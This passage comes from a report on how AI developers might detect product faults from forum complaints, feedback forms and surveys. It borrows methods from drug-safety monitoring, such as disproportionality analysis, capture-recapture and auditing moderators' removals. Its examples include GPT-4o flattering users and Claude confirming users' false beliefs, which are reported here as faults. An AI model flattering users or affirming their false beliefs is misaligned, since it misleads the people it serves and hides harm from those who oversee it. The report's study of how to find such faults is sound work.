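The published cases probably make users look more reliable than they are. A company that investigates complaints and finds a bug has reason to announce it and apologise to customers, but it may not publish anything if it finds no fault. Suppose companies investigate 100 waves of complaints and 30 reflect real faults. If they publish reports on 15 of the real faults and one false alarm, users will have been right in 15 of the 16 published cases but only 30 of the 100 investigations.

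Journalists select cases in a similar way. The deleted Cursor thread became news partly because its author had found a real problem. Nobody has published a list of every wave of complaints about a major AI product with the cause of each, so the share that prove correct is unknown.

### Which faults forums reveal

The table roughly ranks faults by how likely users are to report them. The ranking is a judgement based on these few cases, not a measurement.

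| Kind of fault | Example | What a forum is likely to show | What else a developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious breakdown | Odd characters in Claude's answers in 2025 | Clear complaints, soon after users encounter it | Server records to count affected requests |
| Off-putting behaviour | GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 | Complaints within days, if enough users dislike it | Tests for that behaviour before release |
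| Uneven loss of quality | Claude Code in 2026 | Many vague complaints and a few useful ones | Reproducible examples and tests of the public version |
| Emotional dependence | Some of GPT-4o's most devoted users | Praise, grief and pleas to keep the model | Interviews and records covering many conversations |
| Harm that users don't recognise | False beliefs that Claude confirmed | Few complaints, perhaps even gratitude | Samples of conversations and later contact with users |

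How quickly users notice a fault also depends on whether they are watching the work. One Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious to someone working alongside Claude Code, but may go unnoticed in automated work until three tasks later. By then, the user may blame the wrong step or the wrong product. As people leave more work to AI agents, a forum could receive fewer and later complaints about a fault even if the fault is just as common.

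## What drug safety has learned from voluntary reports

Drug regulators have relied on self-selected reports for much longer than AI developers have. Drug trials, like tests of AI models, can miss rare problems. Once a drug is on sale, doctors, pharmacists and patients can report suspected side effects to the manufacturer or a regulator. Specialists call these spontaneous reports. Like forum posts, they come only from people who noticed something, connected it with the product and took the trouble to write.

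The European Medicines Agency uses the same drug safety definitions as regulators in other countries. Its *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025) defines an adverse event as anything medically unwelcome that happens to a patient who has taken a drug, whether or not the drug caused it. A patient can therefore report a rash without proving its cause. A company can submit the report once it contains an event, a suspected drug, an identifiable patient and an identifiable reporter.

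### How many side effects go unreported

To measure a reporting rate, researchers need a second count of reactions that doesn't depend on volunteers. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had looked intensively for reactions and then checked how many had reached a reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not reached one, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

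Serious reactions went unreported only somewhat less often. In five studies of general practice, a median of 95% of all reactions went unreported, compared with 80% of the more serious ones. The median for serious reactions was still 95% in five hospital studies, and it was 85% in 19 studies that each looked at a particular serious reaction to a particular drug.

Other studies of severe reactions have found very different reporting rates. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin peels away. Only 4% had been reported to the national programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file, as did 47.5% of 80 patients with severe allergic reactions in another Australian study.

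This spread in reporting rates makes it risky to correct a count by multiplying it. Suppose a regulator receives 60 reports of a reaction. At the median reporting rate of 6%, they represent 1,000 cases. At 18% and 2%, the ends of Hazell and Shakir's middle range, they represent about 330 and 3,000 cases, and half of the studies found rates outside that range.

### Publicity and the early peak

A warning letter to doctors, a lawsuit or a news story can prompt people to report reactions they would otherwise have ignored. EMA calls this stimulated reporting and tells companies to treat these reports as ordinary spontaneous reports. Researchers distinguish a notoriety effect, in which reports of the publicised reaction increase, from a ripple effect, in which reports about similar drugs increase too (*Characterization of Antineoplastic Agents Inducing Taste and Smell Disorders*).

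German reports about drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder suggest that the number of reports can change even when the drugs don't. According to *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions*, reports on two of the drugs peaked in 2013, possibly because of published warnings. Reports on the whole group rose between 2017 and 2018, probably because new rules required companies to forward non-serious cases to the EU's database. They fell between 2021 and 2022, perhaps because people were concentrating on reactions to COVID-19 vaccines.

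Advice about what to look for can also increase reports. When Japan promoted vaccination against human papillomavirus, its guidance mentioned that children might faint and recommended watching them afterwards. *Characteristics of Adverse Events Following Immunization Reporting in Children* suggests that this advice may have increased reports of fainting. A developer that asks users to look out for flattery should expect more complaints about it, even if the model hasn't changed.

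Many papers mention the Weber effect, the claim that reports climb for about two years after a drug's launch and then decline. This pattern does not hold for every drug. *Diverging Safety Signals* found it in European reports on only one of three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Some researchers also use the term loosely. *Computational pharmacovigilance of tranexamic acid* describes a "typical Weber effect pattern" in reports that began to rise in 2010 and peaked in 2019, long after that drug's launch.

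An early peak in reports can also reflect real harm. For iguratimod, an arthritis drug, researchers had data on every patient, not only those whose cases were reported. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* found that reactions were most frequent just after launch and became significantly rarer once the company introduced precautions. If complaints about a new AI model fade after a month, users may have tired of complaining, or the developer may have fixed the fault.

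### Comparing reports with other reports

Because regulators rarely know what share of cases people report, they compare reports with one another. Disproportionality analysis tests whether a reaction makes up an unusually large part of the reports about one drug. Here are some invented figures:

| | Reports of fainting | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 400 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 100,000 |

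**reporting odds ratio = (20/400) / (1,000/100,000) = 0.05/0.01 = 5**

The odds that a report concerns fainting are five times as high for drug X as for other drugs. With only 20 reports, chance could have moved the ratio a good deal, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.2 to 7.9. Even the lower end is well above 1, so a regulator would probably take a closer look.

The ratio cancels out some biases. If doctors report everything about drug X half as often as they report on other drugs, the 20 and the 400 are both halved and the ratio stays at 5. If people under-report fainting equally for every drug, the 20 and the 1,000 shrink by the same proportion and the ratio again stays at 5. But the ratio changes when something affects reports of this reaction to this drug in particular, as publicity and selective deletion often do.

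| What happens | Drug X: fainting | Drug X: other | Other drugs: fainting | Other drugs: other | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 400 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 |
| News coverage doubles all reports on drug X | 40 | 800 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 5 |
| News coverage triples reports of fainting on drug X | 60 | 400 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 15 |
| Someone deletes 80% of reports of fainting on drug X | 4 | 400 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1 |
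| Someone deletes half of the other reports on drug X | 20 | 200 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| A scandal over another drug adds 4,000 reports of fainting | 20 | 400 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 1 |

The scandal hides drug X's problem without changing any reports about drug X, an effect specialists call masking. Moderators of an AI forum could remove half of the other reports for an innocent reason, such as moving billing complaints to the help centre, and every remaining fault would look twice as prominent.

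A high ratio doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. Suppose drugs X and Y each have a million users and 20 reports of fainting, but Y has fewer reports of anything else, only 40. Y's ratio is 50, ten times X's, only because its users reported fewer other problems. A high ratio also can't show that the drug caused the reaction. For example, people who take a heart drug may faint because of their heart disease.

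To estimate risk, investigators need the incidence, the number of new cases in a known group of patients over a set period. Databases of spontaneous reports don't record how many people took the drug, so researchers estimate incidence from medical records, insurance claims or new studies. The ratio helps them decide which of thousands of combinations of drug and reaction to investigate this way.

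An AI developer could use the same method to compare complaints about a new version with complaints about older ones. It could also learn from its usage logs how many people used each version, whereas a drug regulator often has to commission a study to find out how many people took a drug.

### Social media as an early warning

Researchers hoped that public posts would reveal side effects before official reports did. The largest test came from WEB-RADR, a European project that ran from 2014 to 2017. In *Assessment of the Utility of Social Media for Broad-Ranging Statistical Signal Detection*, Caster, Dietrich and colleagues (2018) searched millions of Twitter and Facebook posts about 75 drugs from between March 2012 and March 2015. They checked whether standard algorithms could detect 200 safety problems that had already passed expert review and 62 changes to American drug labels. They then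 ran the same algorithms on VigiBase, the World Health Organization's database of reports.

| | Twitter and Facebook | VigiBase |
|---|---|---|
| Telling real problems from false ones, 200 reviewed problems (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | 0.47–0.53 | 0.64–0.69 |
| The same, 62 label changes | 0.48–0.53 | 0.55–0.67 |
| Reviewed problems flagged before their recorded date | 31 (16%) at best | 66 (33%) |
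| Label changes flagged before their recorded date | 4 (6%) at best | 17 (27%) |

The algorithms did no better than guessing on social media. They flagged 16% of the problems early, but this is weak evidence for social media because random alarms will sometimes be early too. The algorithms did better on VigiBase but still failed to flag most of the problems before their recorded dates. Caster and colleagues concluded that this kind of broad search should not replace other safety work.

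Part of the failure came from the software that read the posts. It mostly looked for matching text, so it could easily miss someone who wrote that a pill had turned their head to cotton wool. *The Value of Social Media Analysis for Adverse Events Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 60 studies published since 2017, calls the technique extremely basic even for its time and argues that this severely weakens the conclusion. According to WEB-RADR's *IMI1 Final Project Report*, the software recognised twice as many side effects once researchers added wording from past VigiBase reports. Today's language models should read such posts far better.

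People who post online also differ from those in official databases, and the side effects they report can be less serious. *Can social media data lead to earlier detection of drug‐related adverse events?* (Duh, Cremieux and colleagues, 2016) compared reviews on the website AskaPatient with reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, the reviewers were on average ten years younger, and 2.5% of their accounts of pain were serious, compared with 38.2% in the FDA's database.

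Social media was more useful in narrow areas. WEB-RADR identified "hot spots" such as skin discomfort, drug tolerance and elevated mood, which patients can feel but may never mention to a doctor. The review of 60 studies also found social media useful for information on drug use during pregnancy, which other sources cover poorly. A French comparison found that forum posts contained less information than official reports but more unexpected reactions (*Descriptions of Adverse Drug Reactions Are Less Informative in Forums Than in the French Pharmacovigilance Database but Provide More Unexpected Reactions*). For AI, this suggests reading forums to find faults that nobody thought to test for, and using other sources for the details.

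WEB-RADR also built a phone app for reporting side effects. Reports from the app were slightly less complete than conventional ones but similar in clinical quality, and some helped confirm safety problems. Few people in the EU used the app compared with other reporting routes, but reporting rose markedly in Burkina Faso and Zambia after its launch there. A short form with questions about relevant details seems to have given investigators more useful information than millions of posts written for other readers.

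### The duty to screen company-run sites

Module VI of EMA's Good Pharmacovigilance Practices says that drug companies should regularly screen digital media "under their management or responsibility" for possible side effects (as quoted by the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association). The rule covers sites that a company owns, pays for or controls. EMA's newer guideline adds that donating to a patient group doesn't make a company responsible for the group's site if the company has no control over what appears there.

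| | Site the company controls | Site it does not control |
|---|---|---|
| Must the company look for reports? | Yes, regularly | No |
| What if it finds one? | It assesses the report and passes it on if it qualifies | The same, even if an employee came across it by chance |
| When does the reporting deadline start to run? | When someone posts enough information for a valid report | When the company finds that information |

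The deadline for the most urgent reports is 15 days. A company gets no extra time if it fails to read the posts on its own site, and the same wording implies that it would get none by deleting them. Many posts by anonymous users won't identify a patient or a reporter, in which case the company should try to obtain the missing details.

If this rule applied to AI developers, OpenAI would have to screen its developer forum for reports about ChatGPT, even though the ChatGPT team does not monitor the forum. The rule would probably also cover r/cursor, despite it being on Reddit, if Cursor's employees control the moderation. It would not cover r/ClaudeAI, based on the subreddit's own description of who runs it.

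A weakness of the rule is that a company can avoid the duty to screen by not running a forum, and it has no duty to visit the independent sites where its customers may be more candid. If it does monitor those sites systematically, it must document its aims, sources and methods and deal with any side effects it finds, which could discourage it from looking. However, WEB-RADR reported concern among regulators and companies that treating every social media post as a formal report would make existing monitoring less effective.

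The newer guideline has applied fully in the EU since 18 September 2026, but Module VI still sets the EU's specific requirements until EMA finishes revising it (EMA's *EU implementation strategy of ICH E2D(R1) Guideline* (2026)). The FDA adopted the same international guideline in March 2026 (FDA's *E2D(R1) Post-Approval Safety Data* (2026)). FDA guidance is not binding, but US regulations require companies to report serious and unexpected reactions, whatever the source.

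### What AI has no equivalent of

AI developers have no shared definition of an adverse event that covers ordinary complaints. Some laws define serious incidents, but each developer decides for itself whether a deleted folder or a flattering answer counts as a safety problem. Drug companies must accept a report before anyone knows the cause, but Cursor's forum moderators may remove vague complaints, even from users who know that something went badly wrong.

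AI also lacks a common database that receives complaints from every developer. Drug regulators have several, and the FDA has recently merged its own into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. Since 1 October 2026, companies have had to send it their drug reports in a standard international format (FDA's *E2B(R3) Data Standards; Regional Data Elements and Implementation Schedule*). Disproportionality analysis depends on such pooling because it compares reports about one product with reports about other companies' products. A developer that can compare its new model only with its own older ones won't notice a fault that they all share. The public databases of AI incidents can't replace a common complaints database because they rely heavily on news coverage.

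Finally, AI developers have no duty to pass on complaints, apart from the serious incidents that the EU Code of Practice covers. When a post on a developer's own forum describes a dangerous answer but no such incident, the developer can fix the fault, ignore it or delete the post without telling anyone. A common database would not solve this problem if companies could choose what to send. A company that forwarded every complaint would appear to have the most dangerous product, so its competitors would have a reason to send fewer.

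## Correcting the signal: methods and how well they have been tested

To correct a count of complaints, a developer needs either information or an assumption about the complaints it never received. The information can come from usage logs, a second reporting channel or a random sample. Statistical methods exist for each case, but several will produce a precise-looking answer from a bad assumption.

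### Weighting the reports that arrive

Some subjects attract more feedback than others, and weighting by topic corrects for this. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, 800 about writing and 200 about programming. Users rate 5% of the writing conversations and 40% of the programming ones, which produces 40 and 80 ratings. If 90% of the writing ratings and 50% of the programming ratings are positive, 76 of the 120 ratings (63%) are positive. But two-thirds of the ratings come from programming, which accounts for only a fifth of the conversations. Weighting each topic by its share of conversations gives a positive rate of 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50%, or 82%.

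Inverse-probability weighting counts each report as 1 divided by the chance that someone would make it. In this example, each writing rating stands for 20 conversations and each programming rating for 2.5, which again gives 82%. The method can also correct for moderation. In the earlier example of the noisy fault, 10% of affected users posted and moderators left up half of their posts. Each visible post stood for 20 affected users, so the 100 visible posts represented all 2,000.

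The difficulty is knowing how likely each user is to leave a rating. Suppose 80% of conversations are about writing and the rest are about programming. Users are happy with 90% of the writing conversations and 50% of the programming ones, but unhappy users in both topics are twice as likely to leave a rating. Only 82% of the writing ratings and 33% of the programming ratings will then be positive, and weighting by topic gives an overall satisfaction rate of 72% instead of the true 82%. Weighting also can't recover the views of people who never report anything, because they leave no ratings to weight.

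### A test on simulated chatbot feedback

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to correct for both topic and dissatisfied users' greater readiness to give feedback. To check their answers, they used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 has scored chatbots' responses to varied prompts. They took 20,000 responses and counted the 62% that scored at least seven out of ten as satisfactory. Then they hid the scores and simulated users who rated some of the responses. Satisfied users rated between 2% and 12% of responses, depending on the topic, and dissatisfied users rated up to ten times as many.

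For each topic, an analyst sees only the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings but needs to know three things: what share of responses were good, how often satisfied users leave ratings, and how often dissatisfied users do. Suppose 1,000 responses receive 40 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down. These counts would result if 800 responses were good and ratings came from 5% of satisfied users and 30% of dissatisfied users. Exactly the same counts would result if only 400 were good and 10% of each group left a rating.

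Morandi and Viswanathan's best model uses assumptions about typical reporting rates to choose between such explanations. The starting assumptions are that satisfied users rate about 7% of responses and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times that share, and both figures can vary by topic. The table compares this model with three other methods. The last three columns show each estimate's error in percentage points, depending on how much more often dissatisfied users could leave ratings.

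| Method | Estimated quality (true value 62%) | Error: equally often | Error: up to 10 times | Error: up to 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of thumbs-up | 26% | 2.5 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Inverse-probability weighting by topic | 38% | 0.2 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Model with the same reporting rates for every topic | 85% | 9.8 | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| Best model | 55% | 12.5 | 7.7 | 12.9 |

The estimates in the second column come from the "up to 10 times" setting. In that setting, the best model's 95% interval ran from 38% to 72%, and it contained the true value in all 50 repeats of the simulation. That is much better than the raw average, but a developer could not tell from an interval this wide whether most of its chatbot's answers were good or bad.

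When dissatisfied users were no more likely than others to leave ratings, the best model did worse than the raw average, because it corrected for a bias that wasn't there. A developer could be confident that the correction would help only if it knew that its feedback was badly biased.

The 7% figure also contributed a lot to the model's success. In the main test, users gave a thumbs-up to 4.4% of all responses. Simply dividing 4.4% by 7% gives 62%, almost exactly the right answer. This works because the simulated satisfied users had rating rates between 2% and 12%, with an average of 7%. Assuming 5% instead would have given 87%, and assuming 10% would have given 44%. The model is more flexible than this division, but all 50 repeats drew users' behaviour from the same range, so they do not show how accurate the model is when the assumed figure is wrong.

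Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that developers can get the reporting rates from the counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down on their dashboards. But those counts also depend on quality:

**thumbs-down / thumbs-up = (unhappy users' reporting rate / happy users' reporting rate) × (share unhappy / share happy)**

They acknowledge this and propose setting the reporting rates by assuming that about half of the responses are good. The correction then tends to return that assumption. If 34% of ratings are positive, there are 1.9 thumbs-down for every thumbs-up, so the developer assumes that unhappy users are 1.9 times as likely as happy ones to leave a rating, and the corrected share of good responses is 50%. If 80% of ratings are positive, the result is still 50%. In the full model, the estimate can move away from these loose starting points, but the dashboard contains no independent evidence about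 who reports.

Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the shortcut does little harm if the true quality is between 30% and 70%. Yet their example of why correction matters is a commercial chatbot with 34% positive ratings and a true quality of 83%. For both figures to be right, unhappy users would have to leave ratings about 9.5 times as often as happy ones, five times the shortcut's estimate. The example comes from an earlier publication by Gupta and Morandi (2025), *Bias-Corrected Multi-Agent User Feedback Analysis System for LLM Performance Optimization*. Morandi and Viswanathan call the 83% "recovered", which suggests that it came from a correction rather than a direct measurement, so it is weak evidence that raw feedback can be wrong by 49 points.

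The simulation was also easier than real use in several ways. Its software could not assign 9,768 of the 20,000 responses to a topic, so the researchers dropped them. Unusual conversations are the most likely to fit no topic, and some new faults will appear in them first. Simulated users rated 16.7% of responses, compared with the 0.5% to 5% that the researchers cite for real products. Every simulated rating was accurate, whereas real users gave good ratings to GPT-4o's flattery.

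The method would be even harder to apply to a forum. It requires the total number of conversations on each topic, which a developer could get from its usage logs but an outsider could not. Moderation adds two more unknowns for each topic: the share of complaints that moderators leave up and the share of other posts that they leave up.

### What repeat reports reveal

Repeat reports offer a way to avoid assuming the reporting rate, as Liu and colleagues showed with calls about fallen trees. They count the repeats from the first report until an inspector arrives or a fixed period ends. The simplest version of their estimate pools similar incidents:

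**reporting rate = repeat reports / total time watched after the first report**

Suppose one fallen tree gets four repeat reports in ten days, another gets one in five days and a third gets none in ten. Together they get five repeats in 25 days, or 0.2 a day, which implies a typical delay of about five days before the first report.

For a hazardous tree in poor condition, Liu and colleagues estimated a reporting delay of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or pavements, which is harder to see, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. They checked the method on incidents from Tropical Storm Isaias, which hit New York in August 2020, because they knew roughly when those trees had fallen. Predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88 across 30 groups of incidents sorted by predicted delay, but only 0.20 across single incidents. The method can therefore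 compare kinds of incident or neighbourhoods, but it is poor at estimating when a particular tree fell.

Many people can separately come across the same faulty update to an AI model, just as they can the same fallen tree, and Liu and colleagues mention bug reports on GitHub as a possible use of their method. Suppose users first report two faults on the same day. Over the next ten days, they report one fault 30 more times and the other twice more. The estimated reporting rates are 3 a day and 0.2 a day, so the first fault had probably existed for about eight hours before anyone reported it, and the second for about five days.

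If moderators delete the repeats and keep one thread on each fault, the two faults look identical and nobody can make this estimate. Merging does less damage if the merged thread keeps every reply with its author and time. The 10,069 duplicates in Claude Code's issue tracker are still readable, so an analyst could try the method there. The analyst would have to end the observation period for an issue when the software locks it, because a lack of repeats after that is not evidence about users.

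The method has two further limits on a forum. It requires people to report independently, and Liu and colleagues warn that it doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. A chatbot feeding one person's delusion is also private because no passer-by can report it. The method also measures how fast reports of a fault arrive, not how many people the fault affects. A fault that affects 10,000 users who seldom report problems could have the same reporting rate as one that affects 100 users who report them readily. A developer could still use the results to decide where to test more, just as New York's parks department has considered extra inspections where residents are slow to report.

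### Comparing two lists of faults

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can estimate how many faults a developer has missed. Suppose that in one month a forum reveals 60 different faults and support tickets reveal 50, with 20 faults on both lists. The forum caught 20 of the 50 faults in the tickets, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all faults, there must be 150:

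**total faults = forum faults × ticket faults / faults on both lists = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150**

The two lists contain 90 different faults between them, so the estimate implies that another 60 are on neither.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for this formula. Being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other. Analysts must match entries correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a given list, and no cases may enter or leave the population during the count. The last condition is hard to meet when an AI product changes every week, but the first usually causes the most trouble.

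*The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) describes how to vary the assumption that the lists are independent. The odds ratio in the next table is the odds that a fault on the forum is also in the tickets, divided by the odds that a fault not on the forum is in the tickets. A ratio of 1 means the lists are independent. If 40 faults are only on the forum, 30 are only in the tickets and 20 are in both, the number in neither is 60 (40 × 30 / 20) multiplied by the ratio.

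| Assumed odds ratio | Faults on neither list | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30 | 120 |
| 1 | 60 | 150 |
| 2 | 120 | 210 |
| 3 | 180 | 270 |

We can't tell from the two lists alone which row is right. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues illustrate the danger with four lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war, which contained 4,400 names in total. The estimated number of deaths was 9,691 under one assumption about how the lists were related and 16,941 under another. They conclude that an analyst who can't justify any such assumption shouldn't publish an estimate.

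Severe faults are likely to make forum and support-desk reports positively dependent, because they prompt people to complain in both places. A study of disease reporting, *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, raises the same problem with severe cases and notes that it makes the estimated total too small. Moderators can also make the two lists negatively dependent. Cursor's forum hides posts about login trouble and directs users to email support, so those faults will tend to appear in the tickets and not on the forum. This shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too large. If moderators sent every fault to only one channel, the overlap would be zero and the formula would give no estimate.

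Deletion does less harm if it is unrelated to whether a fault also appears in the tickets. If moderators removed every trace of a randomly chosen half of the forum's faults, the forum list would shrink to 30 and the overlap to 10. The estimate would still be 30 × 50 / 10, or 150, but less precise.

Sorting faults into groups of similar faults can reduce the dependence between lists. Suppose a product has 50 conspicuous faults and 200 subtle ones, and each list catches 80% of the conspicuous faults and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each list will contain 60 faults and 34 will be on both, so the formula gives 106, far below the true 250. Applied to each group separately, it gives the correct totals of 50 and 200. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) uses a weaker assumption of this kind, that two lists are independent among similar cases rather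 than overall. Sorting works only if the developer knows which differences between faults matter.

A third list also helps, because an analyst needs it to assess the dependence between the other two. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* strongly recommends at least three lists for this reason, though only one study in its review had used three. For a developer, the third list could come from an independent community or the feedback command inside the product.

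Matching entries is difficult because two reports of the same problem may describe it differently. A forum post may say that the assistant "ate my project" while a support ticket describes an incorrect file path. If staff miss five of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 150 to 200. *Capture–Recapture, Epidemiology, and List Mismatches* (Seber, Huakau and Simmons, 2000) examines the effect of missed matches when errors in the records obscure that two entries describe the same person.

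Even a perfect estimate would give the number of kinds of fault, not the number of people affected by them. It would also leave out harms that nobody notices, because these cannot appear on either list.

### Adding a random sample

If one of the two lists is a random sample, the sampling guarantees independence, however biased the other list is. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) proposes adding a random sample to voluntary disease testing, which alone cannot show how common a disease is because people who think they are at risk are more likely to get tested. It recommends drawing the random sample after voluntary testing closes for the day, so that the sample doesn't affect who volunteers.

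*Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for voluntary lists that record only positive cases. A forum is such a list, since it contains people who report a fault but not everyone who checked and found none. The paper tests the method on 1,029 breast cancer patients in Atlanta. Hospitals had reported 64 confirmed recurrences. Researchers then reviewed the records of 200 randomly chosen patients and found 31 recurrences, 12 of which the hospitals had already reported.

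The other 19 recurrences were among the 188 sampled patients who were not on the hospitals' list, a rate of 10.1%. Applying that rate to all 965 unlisted patients gives about 97.5 unreported cases, so the estimated total is 161.5 (95% interval 130 to 203.5). The random sample alone gave almost the same estimate, 159.5, with a wider interval of 113 to 206.

The hospitals' list narrowed the interval because it already contained about 40% of the recurrences. A forum where 1% of affected users post would barely narrow it. For most faults, then, the estimate would depend almost entirely on the random sample, and the forum would be useful mainly for identifying what to look for.

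The method also assumes that reviewers can recognise a case. They can usually tell from medical records whether cancer has come back, but a chatbot's usage log may show only that the user asked for legal advice and received an answer, not whether the answer was wrong or the user acted on it. Morandi and Viswanathan recommend comparing their model's results with a small set of conversations that people have judged, which would be a simpler use of the same idea.

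### Surveys and the people who don't answer

A developer can also choose sessions at random and ask users whether anything went wrong. Suppose it samples 10,000 sessions and receives 2,000 replies, 40 of which report a fault. The rate among the replies is 2%, and chance alone would move it by only about 0.6 percentage points either way.

The 8,000 people who did not reply are a much bigger source of uncertainty. If none of them had encountered the fault, the true rate in the sample would be 40 in 10,000, or 0.4%. If all of them had, it would be 8,040 in 10,000, or 80.4%. The survey can't narrow this range without assumptions about the people who did not reply. The width of the range always equals the share who did not reply, here 80 percentage points, so surveying a million sessions with the same response rate would leave it just as wide.

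A rate of 80.4% is implausible for most faults, but ruling it out requires an assumption, which the developer should state. For example, the developer might assume that people who didn't reply were between a third and three times as likely to have encountered the fault as people who replied. The range is then 0.9% to 5.2%. Readers who think three times is too generous or too strict can redo the calculation with a different figure.

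Getting more replies is better than assuming how the silent people would have answered. The hotel experiments described earlier suggest that a direct request can persuade many of them to respond. The developer could choose 400 of the 8,000 people who did not reply at random and try harder to reach them, perhaps by offering a payment. Suppose 300 reply and nine of them report the fault. The rate among the 400 then lies between 2.3% and 27.3%, depending on how many of the remaining 100 would have reported it. Combining this with the first round gives a range of about 2.2% to 22.2% for the whole survey, before allowing for chance. Contacting 4% of the sample again has removed three-quarters of the uncertainty due to silence.

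A random sample of sessions contains more heavy users than a random sample of accounts, so the developer can use it to estimate what share of sessions go wrong but not what share of people are affected. A sample of new sessions also misses people who left the product after a bad answer. To include them, the developer would have to sample from its list of past accounts, if its privacy policy allows this.

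For harms that users don't notice, surveying a random sample of users is little better than reading a forum. Having trained people review a random sample of conversations is more informative.

### Feedback forms that people understand

Some reports are missing because the company provided no obvious place to submit them. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them popular, and found that eight had no way to give feedback about those features. Some feedback forms had no category for harmful, biased or offensive content, and others listed it only in a submenu. Several products allowed feedback on their websites but not in their mobile apps.

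The researchers also built a form and tested it with 13 eBay users, who imagined that an AI feature had gone wrong. Participants readily chose the thumbs-down button for an unhelpful answer, but some who had to report something more serious first searched the menus for a way to report a problem or contact customer support. Users also understood several words differently than designers did. For example, participants took "unsafe" to mean physical danger and did not think of harassment.

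Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons but adding a separate "Report a problem" option for serious harms, legal concerns and bugs. They suggest letting people choose more than one category and add details in their own words, and keeping the safety categories even if few people use them. Keeping those categories makes sense for detection, since a single report can be enough to reveal a problem.

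This study shows where people get confused, but not whether the new form would bring in more reports or a more representative set. All 13 participants were eBay users aged 36 or over. eBay funded part of the work, employed two of the four authors and edited the paper to protect confidential information. Changing a form also means that the numbers of reports before and after the change can't be compared directly. To measure the effect, the developer could keep the old form for a randomly chosen group of users for a few weeks and compare their reports with those from users of the new form.

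Feedback forms also raise privacy concerns. Most of the products the researchers examined did not indicate who would see the feedback or what data would go with it. Many participants expected the form to send the AI's answer and the conversation that led to it. Only two mentioned that it might also send or look up information they had not entered, such as their location or purchase history. One participant disliked sending a session record, partly because it was unclear how far back the record would go. But engineers often need that record to find the fault, so the fairest approach is to tell people what the form will send before they submit it.

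### Recovering what moderators remove

Moderators create the remaining gap, which the developer can measure exactly because it controls the forum. None of the studies discussed so far tested the following measures on an AI company's forum. The case for them rests on reasoning, and the figures are invented.

The first measure is the private copy for the safety team described earlier. The software must make it before any word filter runs, or the team will not receive the messages the filter blocks. The workload should be manageable if the team reads only the posts that moderators or filters remove. If a forum gets 2,700 posts a week and removes 10% of them, the team would have 270 to check, which would take four and a half hours at a minute each. The people who read them should not report to whoever is responsible for the product's public image.

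The second is to log each removal with its reason. The log should record the time, the rule applied, whether a person or a program made the decision, and where the author was told to go instead. It should also record separately whether the post described a fault. "Off-topic" may be an accurate reason for removing a report that ChatGPT gave someone dangerous advice, but a table of reasons alone would count that report only as an off-topic post.

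Moderators will sometimes record this wrongly, by accident or to protect the product, so someone else should audit a random sample. Suppose moderators remove 1,000 posts in three months and mark 30 of them as fault reports, and the auditors confirm all 30. The auditors then read 200 of the other 970, chosen at random, and find six more fault reports. That is 3%, which implies about 29 among the 970 and about 59 in total. The plausible range for the total is wide, roughly 45 to 90. Doerfler and colleagues used the same calculation for cancer recurrences, with hospitals' reports in place of moderators' labels.

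If 240 fault reports remain visible, moderators have left up about 80% of them. If they left up 90% of other posts, the ratio of survival rates is 0.8/0.9, or 0.89, and an analyst can divide the visible odds by 0.89 to undo the effect of moderation. The ratio of reporting rates remains unknown, but the audit would measure the suspected censorship, and in this example the effect is reassuringly small.

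A higher removal rate for critical posts doesn't prove favouritism, since angry users may break more rules. A stricter audit would give a second moderator pairs of posts, one critical and one favourable, that are equally rude or off-topic, without revealing the first moderator's decisions. If the second moderator would treat both posts alike but the first removed only the critical one, the forum's rules don't explain the removal.

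Outsiders can compare the developer's forum with an independent community without the company's help. Comparing two faults is better than comparing two totals, much as drug regulators compare reports with other reports. Suppose an independent community has 80 posts about dangerous advice and 40 about slow responses in one month, while the developer's forum has 20 and 40. Relative to slow responses, dangerous advice is four times as visible in the independent community. Only the removal log could show whether moderators removed posts about it or users preferred to discuss it elsewhere. Outsiders should also copy posts from both communities as they appear, because independent moderators also delete posts.

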